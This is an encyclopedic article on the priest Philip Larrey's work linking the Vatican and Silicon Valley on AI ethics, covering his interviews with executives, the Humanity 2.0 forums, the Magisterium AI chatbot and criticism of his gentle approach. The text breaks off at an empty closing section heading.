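# Philip Larrey as an intermediary between the Vatican and Silicon Valley on AI ethics

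## Who Philip Larrey is and whom he brought to Rome

Philip Larrey (born 8 January 1963) is an American Catholic priest and philosopher who, since the mid-2010s, has introduced technology executives to leaders of the Catholic Church, including Pope Francis. He held the chair of logic and epistemology at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, became its dean of philosophy in 2020, and has taught at Boston College since January 2024. He also chairs Humanity 2.0, a secular foundation that holds forums in Rome. Catholic journalists often consult him about artificial intelligence (AI). Angelus, a Catholic magazine in Los Angeles, described him in a 2024 interview as an "unofficial Catholic chaplain of sorts" to some of Silicon Valley's most influential people. LA Catholics' *Silicon Valley's reaction to pope's encyclical* (2026) introduces him as one of the few people who know the Vatican's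 relationship with Silicon Valley well.

"The Vatican" is shorthand for the Holy See, the pope's central government of the worldwide Church, which has its seat in Vatican City, an independent state inside Rome. A dicastery is a department of that government, roughly equivalent to a state ministry. A pontifical academy is a body of scholars who advise the pope but have no governing authority. The two that matter for AI are the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy for Life. Pontifical universities such as the Lateran teach under papal authority, but a professorship there does not by itself give the holder an office in the Holy See. The *Curriculum Vitae* hosted by Boston College lists many university posts for Larrey but no appointment in a dicastery or an academy. His introductions seem to have rested on personal acquaintance, which leaves few written records, and he is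 the only witness for much of the story.

### From Quine to artificial intelligence

Larrey comes from Mountain View, California, which was a sleepy town in the early 1960s and now houses Google's headquarters. His father taught at a Catholic high school nearby, and the family moved to Seattle a few years after Larrey was born. In 1984 he moved to Rome to prepare for the priesthood, and he studied at the Gregorian University, which the Jesuits run. Vatican Radio (2017) and the biography in Acton Institute's *Philip Larrey* describe him as a priest of the Rome diocese, and his CV mentions no religious order. A photo caption in Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* (2024) puts "SJ", the Jesuits' initials, after his name. This is almost certainly a mistake, which his studies at the Gregorian may explain. In the interview itself, he said only that one could say the Jesuits had raised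 him.

Larrey finished his doctorate in 1994, writing on the American logician W. V. O. Quine and the idea of "ontological commitment". Quine held that a theory commits its believers to the existence of whatever must exist for the theory to be true. In the same year Larrey published an article on Quine's best-known thought experiment, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Quine argued that observing the speaker's behaviour can never settle whether the word means a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or something else.

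Larrey came to AI through teaching. He told Thomas and Joseph, in *Interview with Vatican AI Expert and Author Fr. Philip Larrey*, that he was teaching a course on the nature of human thought in the early 1990s and reasoned that studying how machines simulate thinking would make human thought easier to understand. The evidence for that early date is his own account. The first article in his CV that plainly concerns AI, a set of philosophical reflections on "spiritual machines", dates from 2003, when few theologians or bishops were thinking about the subject.

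Larrey describes AI as a series of algorithms that use logical calculation to reach programmable results, and says it imitates reasoning without actually reasoning. The futurist Ray Kurzweil often asks whether there is still a difference between human and machine once nobody can detect it. Larrey answers that there always will be, because human language comes from the intellect, a power of the soul, and machines have no soul. In *Artificial Humanity* (2019), he argues that the philosophy of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas is the right framework for such questions. Readers who do not accept Aquinas's idea of the soul have little reason to accept Larrey's answer about machines, and he knows that most engineers do not start from that idea. He told Thomas and Joseph that his job was to translate the terms of the Catholic tradition into words the technology industry can follow.

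Larrey recounts a conversation with an engineer in San Francisco who was interested in uploading minds to computers. The engineer asked him whether the soul could be separated from the body. Larrey said yes, and that this is called death. The engineer protested that he did not want to kill anyone. When Larrey added that no technology would ever separate the two, the engineer replied that people were already working on it.

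### The interview books

Larrey got to know executives largely by interviewing them. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jared Cohen, who ran the company's think tank, Google Ideas, published *The New Digital Age*, a book of predictions about life and politics online. Larrey recalled in *Big Data*, the text of his conversation with the two men, that their book first convinced him to seek out important people and question them about digital technology. His first collection, *Futuro ignoto* ("Unknown Future"), came out in Italian in 2014. Penguin then published *Connected World* in 2017, with conversations on 15 topics that, according to Crux (2017), ranged from cyber security to social media and the future of design.

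Besides Schmidt and Cohen, the people in *Connected World* include Martin Sorrell, then head of the advertising group WPP; Maurice Lévy, then head of its French rival Publicis; a former Alitalia pilot; and an engineer from the Motorola team that built the cell phone. The engineer told Larrey that the team had meant to connect people, but that he now saw the device keeping them apart.

Penguin Random House's *Philip Larrey* presents the book as the result of dialogues with industry leaders whom he met at the Vatican. If so, his post at a papal university gave him access to executives, and the book gave them a reason to sit down with him. A book interview also takes a busy executive only about an hour. Some of the ties lasted. Lévy, whom Larrey calls a wonderful friend, later joined the board of Humanity 2.0.

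The book was launched on 28 March 2017 in Vatican Radio's building and introduced by Cardinal George Pell, who headed the Holy See's economic department, which suggests that Larrey had some standing in Rome. Pell told the audience that "malign super-intelligent robots" did not worry him. He was more concerned about what evil people might do with clever machines and whether there would be enough work. Chris Altieri of Vatican Radio, one of the interviewees, said the most important thing about the book was its existence, since outsiders seldom hear such powerful people think out loud. The following month Larrey took the book to Harvard Business School, MIT and Boston College, which he joined seven years later.

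### Schmidt and Cohen at the Vatican, January 2016

Schmidt's visit is the best documented of Larrey's introductions, though the record is incomplete. On 14 January 2016, *Pope Francis Is Meeting With Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Huddleston, 2016) cited a Guardian report that the pope would see Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, for 15 minutes the next day. Google declined to comment. The audience took place on Friday 15 January, with Cohen present, and Religion News Service's *Pope Francis meets Google chief* also gave its length as 15 minutes. The Vatican also declined to comment.

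Rome Reports' *Pope Francis meets with Google executive, Eric Schmidt* (2016) shows the last moments of the meeting. Schmidt tells Francis, "I want to work with you to make these points", and then, "We will make it happen", but the footage doesn't make clear which points he means. Francis asks Schmidt to pray for him. Cohen asks for a note of advice for his 22-month-old daughter, Zelda, and the pope writes one.

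The meeting struck observers as odd. Religion News Service cited the church blogger Rocco Palmo, who said popes do not receive company bosses in private because that could look like an endorsement of their products. If that was the custom, Francis did not follow it that year. Davis (2026), in *The Vatican reaches out to Silicon Valley*, an article evidently written while Francis was still pope, lists audiences for Apple's Tim Cook later the same month, Instagram's Kevin Systrom in February and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in August.

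Larrey's name appears in none of these accounts, but other sources point to his involvement. A photograph from the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, printed in Angelus, shows him introducing Schmidt to the pope, according to its caption. When Larrey later asked Schmidt about the audience, Schmidt began his answer with "Well, you were there". The Tablet's *Catholic priest at Davos on AI and the soul* (2020) credits him with having "helped arrange" the meeting. Larrey was almost certainly present and probably helped with the arrangements, though others may have helped too, and it remains unclear who first approached whom or which Vatican office agreed to the meeting.

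Schmidt gave Larrey an outline of his conversation with Francis, although Davis wrote that neither side had disclosed what they talked about. Schmidt wanted to know the pope's view of the internet, and Francis told him he worried about people who no longer talk at the dinner table because they are all on their phones. The pope also wanted the technology to reach everyone, not just an elite, and he listened to Schmidt's views on how it spreads. Before the audience, Schmidt had told Larrey that he looks up his companions' claims on Google over dinner, a coincidence Larrey did not remark on.

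Schmidt's outline does not include artificial intelligence. The practical matter he and Larrey discussed afterwards was publicity for the pope. Larrey said he and his colleagues were working with people at YouTube to spread the pope's message. Schmidt wanted to get the pope a television station with two billion viewers, and Larrey lamented in reply that a pope with such a strong public image drew so few clicks.

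### How he interviews

Larrey introduces the published conversation as a talk that took place in Rome before the audience, but this is true only of the first half, with both men. The second half, with Schmidt alone, took place most of a year later. In it, Schmidt mentions the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He also says that he met "President-Elect Donald Trump here in New York" the day before, so they spoke between the election in November 2016 and the inauguration in January 2017.

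In Rome, Larrey and his guests discussed how well the predictions in *The New Digital Age* had held up. Schmidt conceded that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and the rise of the terrorist group ISIS had turned out worse than he and Cohen expected. Larrey said his students asked why they should learn anything they could google. He said he had supported Wi-Fi in lecture halls, though many of his colleagues opposed it, and that the professor is to blame if students spend the class on Facebook.

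In New York, Schmidt defined AI as computers doing things that humans appear capable of doing. He called Google's use of it "very tactical" and said it improved search, advertising, translation and image recognition. When Larrey raised the subject of jobs, Schmidt said there was no negative effect yet, and that nobody was anywhere near asking whether these systems have souls. Larrey, a philosopher, had spent two decades on that question, but he asked only whether it might come up later and whether Schmidt was concerned now. Schmidt answered "You never say never" to the first and said he was not concerned for the next few years. Larrey then moved on to the meaning of machine learning.

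He pressed harder on privacy. A European court had ordered Google to honour a "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask it to remove links to damaging information about them. Larrey said that Google looks like Big Brother if it suppresses links and careless of privacy if it does not. Schmidt answered that the court had left the company no choice and that governments ought to make such decisions. He gave the example of a drunk sixteen-year-old whose misbehaviour at a party ends up online as a video, which he said was unfair to her, though common. When Larrey asked whether he was "just going to leave it at that", Schmidt admitted that he did not know how to fix it.

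It was the sharpest question in the conversation, but Larrey soon softened it by asking whether people sometimes blame technology for what human beings do. Schmidt agreed that a person had posted the video, and Larrey concluded that the technology was not at fault. A few minutes earlier, Schmidt had named YouTube, which Google owns, among the places where teenagers' mistakes would remain for decades, but Larrey did not ask what YouTube might do about it.

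The exchange on driverless cars went much the same way. Schmidt argued that about 1.3 million people die on the world's roads each year, so a technology that halved the toll would be worth having even if imperfect. He expected it within a year or two. Larrey asked whether people would accept imperfect cars, then whether the cars would have an ethical system. Schmidt said they had rules for protecting everyone, and that the textbook cases in which a car must choose whom to hit "don't really happen". He said the car would simply stop quickly. Larrey laughed, said these were really interesting ethical quandaries, and dropped the subject.

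Larrey didn't press Schmidt on personal data either. Schmidt said he worried more about what governments hold than about what Google holds, because government systems are easier to break into, and Larrey next asked about mobile phone numbers. An investigative reporter would have pursued several of these answers further. Larrey wanted a record of how such people think and a relationship that would continue after the recording. He got both, and Schmidt told him at the end, "I want to stay connected."

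### The other names

Larrey's name often appears with lists of technology leaders, but the evidence behind these lists varies greatly. The evidence for Schmidt is the photograph and a long published conversation. Sorrell and Lévy were interviewed in a book from a major publisher, but that alone does not show that Larrey took either of them to meet a pope.

Larrey himself is the source for his contacts with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He told Angelus that both men had personally assured him their systems were safe. He told Thomas and Joseph that he and Altman "connect every now and then", and that Altman had meant to speak to his class at Boston College during a trip to Harvard and MIT but could not fit it in. These claims are specific and modest, and a person would have little reason to invent them, but the record contains no confirmation from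 Altman or Hassabis. The DeepMind link is slightly better supported, because Larrey told Schmidt in 2016 that he had met its team in London, which would have been easy to check at the time.

The evidence that Larrey brought technology leaders to Rome is weakest for the most famous of them. We Over Me's *AI CEOs seek moral clarity from the Vatican*, the publicity for a 2026 podcast with Larrey, lists Elon Musk, Zuckerberg, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Cisco's Jeetu Patel, along with Altman and Hassabis, as technology leaders who have visited the Vatican, but does not state that Larrey brought them. Davis describes Francis's meetings with Zuckerberg and with Smith, who talked to the pope about AI, without mentioning Larrey. The Tablet reported that Smith had also met Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the Pontifical Academy for Life. Larrey quotes Musk's public remarks, and both men signed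 the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Larrey by his own count at about number 1,472. Technologists also had other routes to the Vatican, including the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings with Church officials that began in 2016 through another priest, Éric Salobir.

### Davos, January 2020

Most of Larrey's public work is less glamorous. The events in his Boston College CV, which run to September 2022, are mainly lectures and panels, many of them in Italy, for chambers of commerce, universities, a law firm and the occasional festival. The list omits the Schmidt audience, probably because Larrey was recording talks, not introductions.

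In January 2020 Larrey sat on three panels in three days in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers government and business leaders each year. The panels covered ethical AI, faith and technology, and practical uses of AI. A company called Wisekey sponsored the first, an interfaith group from the United Arab Emirates sponsored the second, and the third was part of an event called Caspian Week, so these look like side events to the Forum's main programme. Larrey spoke for himself, while Cardinal Peter Turkson, who worked at the dicastery for integral human development, conveyed the pope's message to the Forum. Larrey told The Tablet that he liked meeting people in Davos, though he joked that everyone there was a VIP who felt entitled to rule the world.

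In the same interview he said that the smartest technology companies wanted to talk to the Church because it has thought for 2,000 years about what it means to be human. Others had made clear that they had no interest in talking to the Vatican. "They want to do their own thing," he said, adding that they were putting a lot of money into projects to extend their lives or escape death. If he is right, the people whose questions about immortality he would most like to answer are among the least likely to come to Rome, and his impressions of what technologists believe come mostly from those willing to talk to a priest.

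## The Humanity 2.0 foundation and its forums in Rome

Besides introducing executives one at a time, Larrey brings groups to Rome through Humanity 2.0, the non-profit foundation he chairs. The foundation calls itself a "Human Flourishing Accelerator" and aims to identify "impediments to human flourishing" and remove them by getting companies, public bodies and religious institutions to work together. Flourishing means living well as a whole, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. The impediments the foundation has targeted have included risky pregnancies, untrustworthy news and companies with poor ethics.

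Matthew Sanders, a Canadian technology entrepreneur, is the foundation's chief executive. In a 2019 speech, transcribed in ESG News' *Matthew Sanders and Fr. Philip Larrey Deliver Opening Address at Humanity 2.0*, he called it "a secular foundation, meaning it is areligious", and said this let it work with all people of goodwill. But the foundation's home page opens with a passage from Thomas Aquinas on what is "necessary for the salvation of man". "Secular" seems to mean that the foundation is independent of the Church and asks nobody to share its beliefs, though its inspiration is plainly Catholic.

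The advisory board has 12 members, including Larrey and Sanders. The others include Maurice Lévy of Publicis; Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, who used to run Google's partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa; and Tae Yoo, former head of corporate affairs at the network equipment maker Cisco. The only other priest is David Nazar, a Jesuit identified in the board's list as rector of the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome. D'Asaro Biondo and Yoo had managed their companies' outside relations, which is useful experience for a foundation that wants partners, but neither had been in charge of building AI.

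### Meeting at the Vatican

Crux reported in 2019 that the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with poverty, migration and social justice, supported Humanity 2.0, but did not specify what form the support took. The foundation's programmes for 2019 and 2024 list the dicastery among the participating organisations.

Much of the welcome probably came through Cardinal Peter Turkson, who worked at that dicastery before he became chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Larrey told Boston College that Turkson had been "a true guide and mentor" in organising the forums. The 2019 forum met at the Teutonic College, a residence for priests beside St Peter's Basilica. By November 2022, Turkson was at the academy and the forum had moved to the academy's headquarters, the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens.

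Humanity 2.0 ran the forums and found the sponsors. A meeting in such a place is not an act of the Holy See, even if a cardinal welcomes the foundation's guests. The Holy See acts when the pope or a dicastery issues a document, signs an agreement or makes a decision in its own name.

The location was still part of the appeal. Sanders told the 2019 audience that they were meeting at the "epicenter of the largest and most influential institution in human history". He reminded them that the Church supports over 140,000 schools and manages about 26% of the world's healthcare facilities, and he called it one of the "existing global platforms" that the foundation hoped to use. The day in 2022 ended with a tour of St Peter's. Visiting executives could easily have thought that the Vatican itself had invited them.

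### From pregnancy to artificial intelligence

The foundation held a forum in 2018 on pregnancy, the future of the internet and "human-centered civilizations". The internet session was about trust in the news. According to Humanity 2.0's *2018 Forum*, the goal of a forum was to pick one venture likely to "fundamentally alter human life on earth" and rally support for it.

The morning of the next forum, on 10 May 2019, was devoted to maternal health. Sanders said it was astonishing that humanity had no "effective gold standard" for giving mother and child the best outcome, and that pregnancy received less funding than male pattern baldness. The foundation responded with a Humanity 2.0 Lab, led by Morad Fareed, co-founder of the wellness company Delos. Former Maltese president Marie-Louise Coleiro Preca and the dean of Harvard's school of public health spoke in support.

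The next session introduced Project Vision, a plan to work out what makes people flourish and to identify and rank the greatest obstacles. Sanders argued that without such a ranking, charitable work was like playing whack-a-mole. The afternoon was spent on Larrey's own project, a School of Business Ethics that would train leaders and advise companies. Humanity 2.0's published programme for the day lists speakers from Google, Cisco, Salesforce, Dell and IKEA, along with Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of how technology companies capture attention.

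AI was a minor topic in 2019. The last panel was called "Emerging Tech for Good", and one of the Project Vision speakers, John Havens, ran an engineering association's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Technology was more prominent at a separate event that the foundation and the Lateran organised at the Teutonic College around *The transHuman Code*, a 2019 book by David Fergusson and Carlos Moreira. WISeKey, which sponsored one of Larrey's panels at Davos, describes the Teutonic College event as an effort to "catalyze awareness" about technology and humanity.

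On 3 and 4 November 2022 the foundation held a forum on human flourishing in cooperation with Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Archbishop Paglia, whose academy had launched the Rome Call two years earlier, gave the opening address. The first session was about whether flourishing had an established definition, and later sessions covered what a shared framework for measuring it might look like and how that could help investors and philanthropists. In a GlobeNewswire (2022) release, Sanders called the forum "the catalytic event needed to jump start the human flourishing movement". No session in the programme from Humanity 2.0 has AI in its title, though the forum took place less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

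The forum on 23 May 2024 was the first to put AI at the top of the programme. After a welcome from Turkson, Larrey gave a half-hour talk on the perils and opportunities of emerging technology, and Sanders then chaired a panel called "Beyond the Doom and Boom Binary". The talk and panel together lasted an hour and a quarter. A session on the economy "in the Age of AI & Robotics" came late in the afternoon, and most of the time in between was spent on frameworks for flourishing. Larrey had been writing about AI for two decades by then, but his foundation made it the leading subject only after ChatGPT had brought it to wide public attention.

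### What Larrey and Ruan said in 2024

Larrey told the forum that the right framework for judging whether people are using AI correctly "is that of human flourishing". *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference* (McLellan, 2024) reports that he cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs in the long term. He said the ability to produce such tools quickly was no reason to do so before finding a way for people to adapt. He also warned of a tendency to give AI systems "more and more autonomy" because they do the work well.

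The warning about autonomy describes a danger that can grow without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Each time a system does a task well, it seems sensible to give it another, and people may end up with less control than they would have agreed to at the start. Larrey's test is harder to apply because it depends on the definition of flourishing, which his own forum had treated as an open question eighteen months earlier. A company could argue that a product that eliminates dull jobs helps people flourish, while the workers who lose those jobs could argue the opposite, and the test alone is not enough to decide who is right.

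Keyun Ruan, who spoke on the panel, asked, "Why do we need AGI?" Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed human intelligence across a wide range of situations. Ruan said the world had never properly discussed what AGI would be for. She questioned whether anyone should build something more intelligent than humans "when society is not ready", and pointed out that far less money was going into ethics, human flourishing and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) than into AGI itself. She wanted to balance the two "before we race into AGI".

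Ruan was probably speaking for herself. McLellan identified her as chief information security officer at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which would make her remarks a criticism from inside one of the companies in the race. But the programme that Humanity 2.0 published lists her only as founder and chair of the Happiness Foundation. Google was a sponsor in 2019 and a participating organisation in 2022, but it does not appear among the participants in 2024.

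OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are missing from the 2024 list too, so when Larrey's foundation finally made AI its main topic, it had no official representatives of the companies building the most powerful systems. Of the companies that took part, SingularityNET, which runs a decentralised marketplace for AI algorithms, had the most direct stake in AGI. Its chief operating officer, Janet Adams, called AI's potential for good "unparalleled" and asked who would develop AGI "and with what values". The Methuselah Foundation and the Lifespan Extension Advocacy Foundation, which campaign for longer human lives, also took part.

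Another speaker, the bioethicist Father Michael Baggot, warned about deepfakes and about "artificial intimacy" platforms that make money from lonely people, but he also saw uses for AI in medical diagnosis and tutoring. The economist Dennis Snower, who also spoke, told McLellan that the pursuit of profit and shareholder value was driving AI and did not match what people need to flourish.

### Results and sponsors

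None of the four forums appears to have produced a signed company commitment, a technical standard or a joint statement on AI. Sydney Hyndman, an intern at the UNESCO bioethics chair where Baggot is a research scholar, wrote that the 2024 forum developed "a theoretical framework" for specialists in different fields to work together. This is the most concrete result reported, and it comes from a sympathetic account.

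Project Vision shows how slowly the work went. In 2019 its purpose was to identify and rank the obstacles to flourishing. In 2022 the participants were discussing what flourishing is. In 2024 Sanders presented "Phase 2", which was to identify, triage and index the obstacles. Five years after the launch, the ranking meant to guide the foundation's other work was still only planned. Agreeing across cultures on what makes a good life is hard, but Larrey had opened the 2019 forum by saying that analysis was not enough and that he hoped everyone in the room would commit to action.

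The forums did give people a chance to meet, though the effect of those meetings is harder to measure. The programmes list only who was there, not whether a conversation over dinner in the Vatican later changed what an executive did.

Sponsors helped pay for all this. The foundation's published lists do not give amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money came from technology companies. In 2019 the sponsors included Google, Cisco, the hospital group Dignity Health and several small technology firms. In 2024 they were SingularityNET, the Gregorian University and research centres at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania.

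The European arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, sponsored the forum of 3–4 November 2022. On 9 November, Humanity 2.0 (2022) announced a partnership with the European arm to use blockchain technology for social projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Sponsors' representatives also spoke on the panels. Of the six speakers on "Emerging Tech for Good" in 2019, three came from the sponsors BurstIQ, Uulala and Pledgecamp. A fourth was Robert Grant, whose "association" Larrey had thanked for its support that morning. An FTX Europe executive spoke in 2022 on what a flourishing framework could do for business, and Adams spoke for SingularityNET in 2024. Conferences often give sponsors speaking slots, and sponsorship does not prove that anyone bought a favourable hearing. But some of the speakers on technology at the Vatican were there partly because their companies had paid, which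 matters when a forum presents itself as a neutral place to discuss the common good.

### Magisterium AI

Larrey also sits on the advisory board of Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholic teaching. ("Magisterium" is the Church's word for its teaching authority.) Sanders founded and runs Longbeard, the company that makes the chatbot. Larrey told Boston College in 2024 that he had "always endorsed and supported" it.

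Sanders has said that the idea for Magisterium AI came from learning that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine. In April 2024 the tool drew on more than 5,700 official Church documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Brasch later reported in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* that the collection had grown to 27,000 documents and that Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users. Even the larger collection is far too little text to train a fluent chatbot from scratch, so the tool almost certainly combines a general language model with a search through the Church's documents. Its answers link to their sources, which lets readers check them. When Sanders asked what the Church says about Islam, for example, the tool replied that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem" and cited six documents.

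Links do not guarantee a correct answer. *Catholic chat bot* (McLellan, 2024) reports that the tool answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when such a blessing was appropriate. Sanders responded that the tool was more useful in some cases than in others, and that anyone who got a doubtful answer should talk to a human being. This advice is sensible, but the people most likely to rely on a chatbot for doctrine are the least likely to notice when it is out of date.

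Larrey said the developers were very talented and understood the risks. He may well be right, but he is not an independent judge, because Sanders is chief executive of the foundation Larrey chairs and Larrey advises on Sanders's product. Some of the press coverage has a similar connection. Shiner (2026) disclosed in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* that Longbeard had sponsored the article's publisher, Crux, for many years.

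### The Builders AI Forum

Humanity 2.0 does not seem to have held another forum since May 2024. Sanders has focused instead on the Builders AI Forum, which he founded in October 2024, according to Elhabbal's *New CEO of Catholic AI group*. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Building Catholic AI* gives the forum's aim as supporting "AI products that serve the Church's mission" and lists Catholic AI companies, investors and researchers as the intended guests. The forum mainly helps Catholics build and use AI themselves, which is a narrower and more practical purpose than Humanity 2.0's attempt to interest secular companies in a shared idea of the good life.

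In November 2025, Larrey took part in a meeting of some 200 people from 160 organisations at the Gregorian. Sanders and Nazar, both members of Humanity 2.0's advisory board, chose the participants, and a third board member led one of the workshops. Larrey told Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum* that this was the second meeting, after one at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences the year before. Elhabbal calls it the first major conference, which would make sense if the 2024 meeting was a smaller, founding one.

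Larrey's workshop was called "Towards a Catholic Turing Test: Defining and Detecting Consciousness". Alan Turing's original test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Larrey's group had to design a version based on the Catholic understanding of the person. This task is hard to reconcile with his answer to Kurzweil. If that answer is right, a machine could pass any test of its behaviour without settling the question he cares about.

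Pope Leo XIV sent the participants a written message, which the Holy See Press Office published as *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Builders AI Forum* (2025). He wrote that the question was not only what AI can do but "who we are becoming through the technologies we build". The message did not make the forum a Vatican body or endorse the products on show. Sanders opened the next meeting at the Gregorian on 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether Larrey attended.

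## Larrey's case for friendly dialogue, and the objections to it

Larrey's introductions and forums rest on his belief that companies will build AI whatever the Church thinks. "I don't think you can put the genie back in the bottle," he said in March 2023 in Catholic News Service's *AI and the meaning of life*. He thought the market motivation was too strong for anyone to stop it. If so, the Church can only choose whether to have a say. He told Angelus that many people in Silicon Valley realise they are creating the future, and that he would prefer them to do it with the Church's input.

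That same month, the open letter that Larrey signed asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He can want a pause and doubt that one will happen without contradicting himself. But even if nobody can stop AI as a whole, people can refuse particular uses of it. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a speech of 30 October 2026 in which Pope Leo said that the future of AI "is not pre-determined" and that people must "when necessary, reject its applications". Larrey seldom mentions refusal when he describes what he tells executives.

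### Why executives might listen

Larrey thinks the people who build AI have questions they cannot answer themselves. He told Catholic News Service that they ask what consciousness and human nature are and what life is for. In Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024), he said that people also ask him whether an AI, which needs no body and calculates better than humans, is like an angel. The comparison has some basis in Thomas Aquinas, who described angels as minds without bodies.

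Others have heard similar questions. Cootsona runs AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he recalls that staff at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told him the questions had become "too big for us". Camosy (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's view of humanity, although transhumanism, the movement to escape the limits of human biology through technology, has some support there.

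Larrey thinks technology executives will come to Rome only if nobody condemns them first. He told Angelus that they would stay home if the Church told them to sell their companies or destroy their projects before visiting. His model is Pope Francis, who "doesn't wag his finger" at the executives he meets.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gives some independent support for this. He told Elias Wachtel, a writer for The Atlantic, that he recruits other executives for the Minerva Dialogues partly by promising that the Catholics there don't try to convert anyone and often just ask questions. At one meeting, Hoffman wondered whether AI might be better than human judges at criminal sentencing if engineers could get the technology right. A Catholic participant asked whether people have a right to be judged by other people. The question challenged Hoffman's premise without accusing him of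 anything, and he still remembered it years later.

Larrey's own contribution is philosophical. In *Human-Centered AI*, a June 2023 interview in the National Catholic Register, he said executives tell him they can't discuss these things without a framework. He offers one from Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that every physical thing consists of matter and a form that organises it. In a living thing the form is the soul, which distinguishes a living body from a corpse. A person is therefore soul and body together, and the soul is not like a file stored in the brain. On this view, an engineer who copied someone's memories onto a computer would have copied information but not the person.

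Larrey told Thomas and Joseph in 2024 that he was preparing a crash course on Aquinas to take to San Francisco. He admitted that his own students had found the reading difficult and not particularly liked it. Engineers may not get far, since they have less time and won't be tested on it. But Larrey thinks they will at least try if they trust the person explaining it, and he called trust the key to all these relationships.

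### The flourishing question

Larrey advises executives to ask, before making a decision, whether it promotes human flourishing or prevents it. He concedes that this "sounds generic", but nobody needs to be Catholic to use it. He points to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded an institute for human-centred AI at Stanford and works from an entirely non-religious point of view.

Some cases are easy to judge, such as the criminals Larrey described to Thomas and Joseph, who imitate a daughter's voice on the telephone and ask her parents for $20,000. He called this a use of technology against human flourishing. He was more permissive about ChatGPT at the Lateran. When a colleague wanted to ban it, Larrey replied that students would use it anyway and that teachers should find out how it could help students understand a subject. He had used it to write an essay on Aquinas's idea of the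 soul, asking for better quotations as he went along, and a professor of medieval philosophy gave the result an A-minus. But Larrey already knew the material, unlike most students who need the chatbot's help.

Job losses are a harder question for Larrey. "Obviously, if you're going to lose your job, that's not flourishing," he says in Lambert's *Holy Ghost in the machine*. He notes that Pope Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 letter on labour, that people need work for their dignity, but suggests that AI may eventually make this untrue. Asked what people must do with AI to flourish, he answered, "we really don't know the answer to that yet."

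In the same interview, Larrey said that flourishing has six domains. He probably had in mind the list that Harvard's Human Flourishing Program uses: happiness, health, meaning, character, close relationships and financial security. The list makes the question more precise but does not settle conflicts between the domains. A companion chatbot might make a lonely man happier this evening but less likely to call a friend next week. Its maker could point to the first effect and honestly answer that the product promotes flourishing.

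### The profit motive

Larrey's greatest concern is money. He told Angelus that the market incentive is "driving everything" and seems nearly impossible to overcome when he talks to chief executives and engineers. He asks them to "relativize" it, pleading "Don't make money your only motivation," but does not expect anyone to stop caring about profit. In Inside the Vatican's *An interview with Fr. Philip Larrey, PhD*, he named a second motive, control over a technology that will matter to the whole world.

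This worry weakens Larrey's case for private dialogue more than he seems to notice. Friendship can change what an executive wants, but an executive with good intentions still has investors and competitors. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point about his own company at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* in May 2026. He said that incentives will always influence people at the laboratories, however sincerely they mean to do the right thing (Olah 2026).

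If Olah is right, a particular chief executive's moral character matters less than Larrey thinks. Laws can change what is profitable, because they bind competitors too. Larrey favours regulation, and he told Thomas and Joseph that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he was more than open to it. But Larrey told Angelus that the world needs a global framework for AI and will probably never get one.

### Is he too easy on them?

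Larrey raises this criticism himself. He told Angelus that some people say he is "too easy" on Eric Schmidt, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He says he understands the complaint, but that it is important not to demonise such people or assume they want to rule the world: "You can either try and deal with them or alienate them."

A journalist in San Francisco put the objection to Larrey more bluntly, saying that Altman was the problem. Larrey answered that Altman was part of the solution. When she said Altman was interested in money, Larrey said this was untrue and that Altman was very conscientious. Yet just before telling this story in an interview, he had called Altman "obviously dedicated to making money". Both descriptions may be fair, but he gave the less flattering one only to a friendly audience.

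There are options between dealing with executives and alienating them. A friend can ask a follow-up question when an answer is weak, which Larrey mostly did not do when he interviewed Schmidt. Some people in the industry invite criticism, as Olah did when he told the audience at the Vatican that the laboratories need "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". But when Pope Leo called for "moral discernment" in AI development in November 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen replied with a meme mocking him, which he later deleted. Larrey is right that some powerful people take even mild criticism badly, but he may be wrong to treat them all as if they do.

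It is also unclear how much attention his gentle approach has won. In a 2026 interview with Angelus News, shortly after the encyclical came out, he said he had heard "nothing" about it from his contacts in Silicon Valley and thought many of them would ignore it. Three months after the release, however, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that the document was gaining ground among technology leaders and policymakers.

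### What the companies gain

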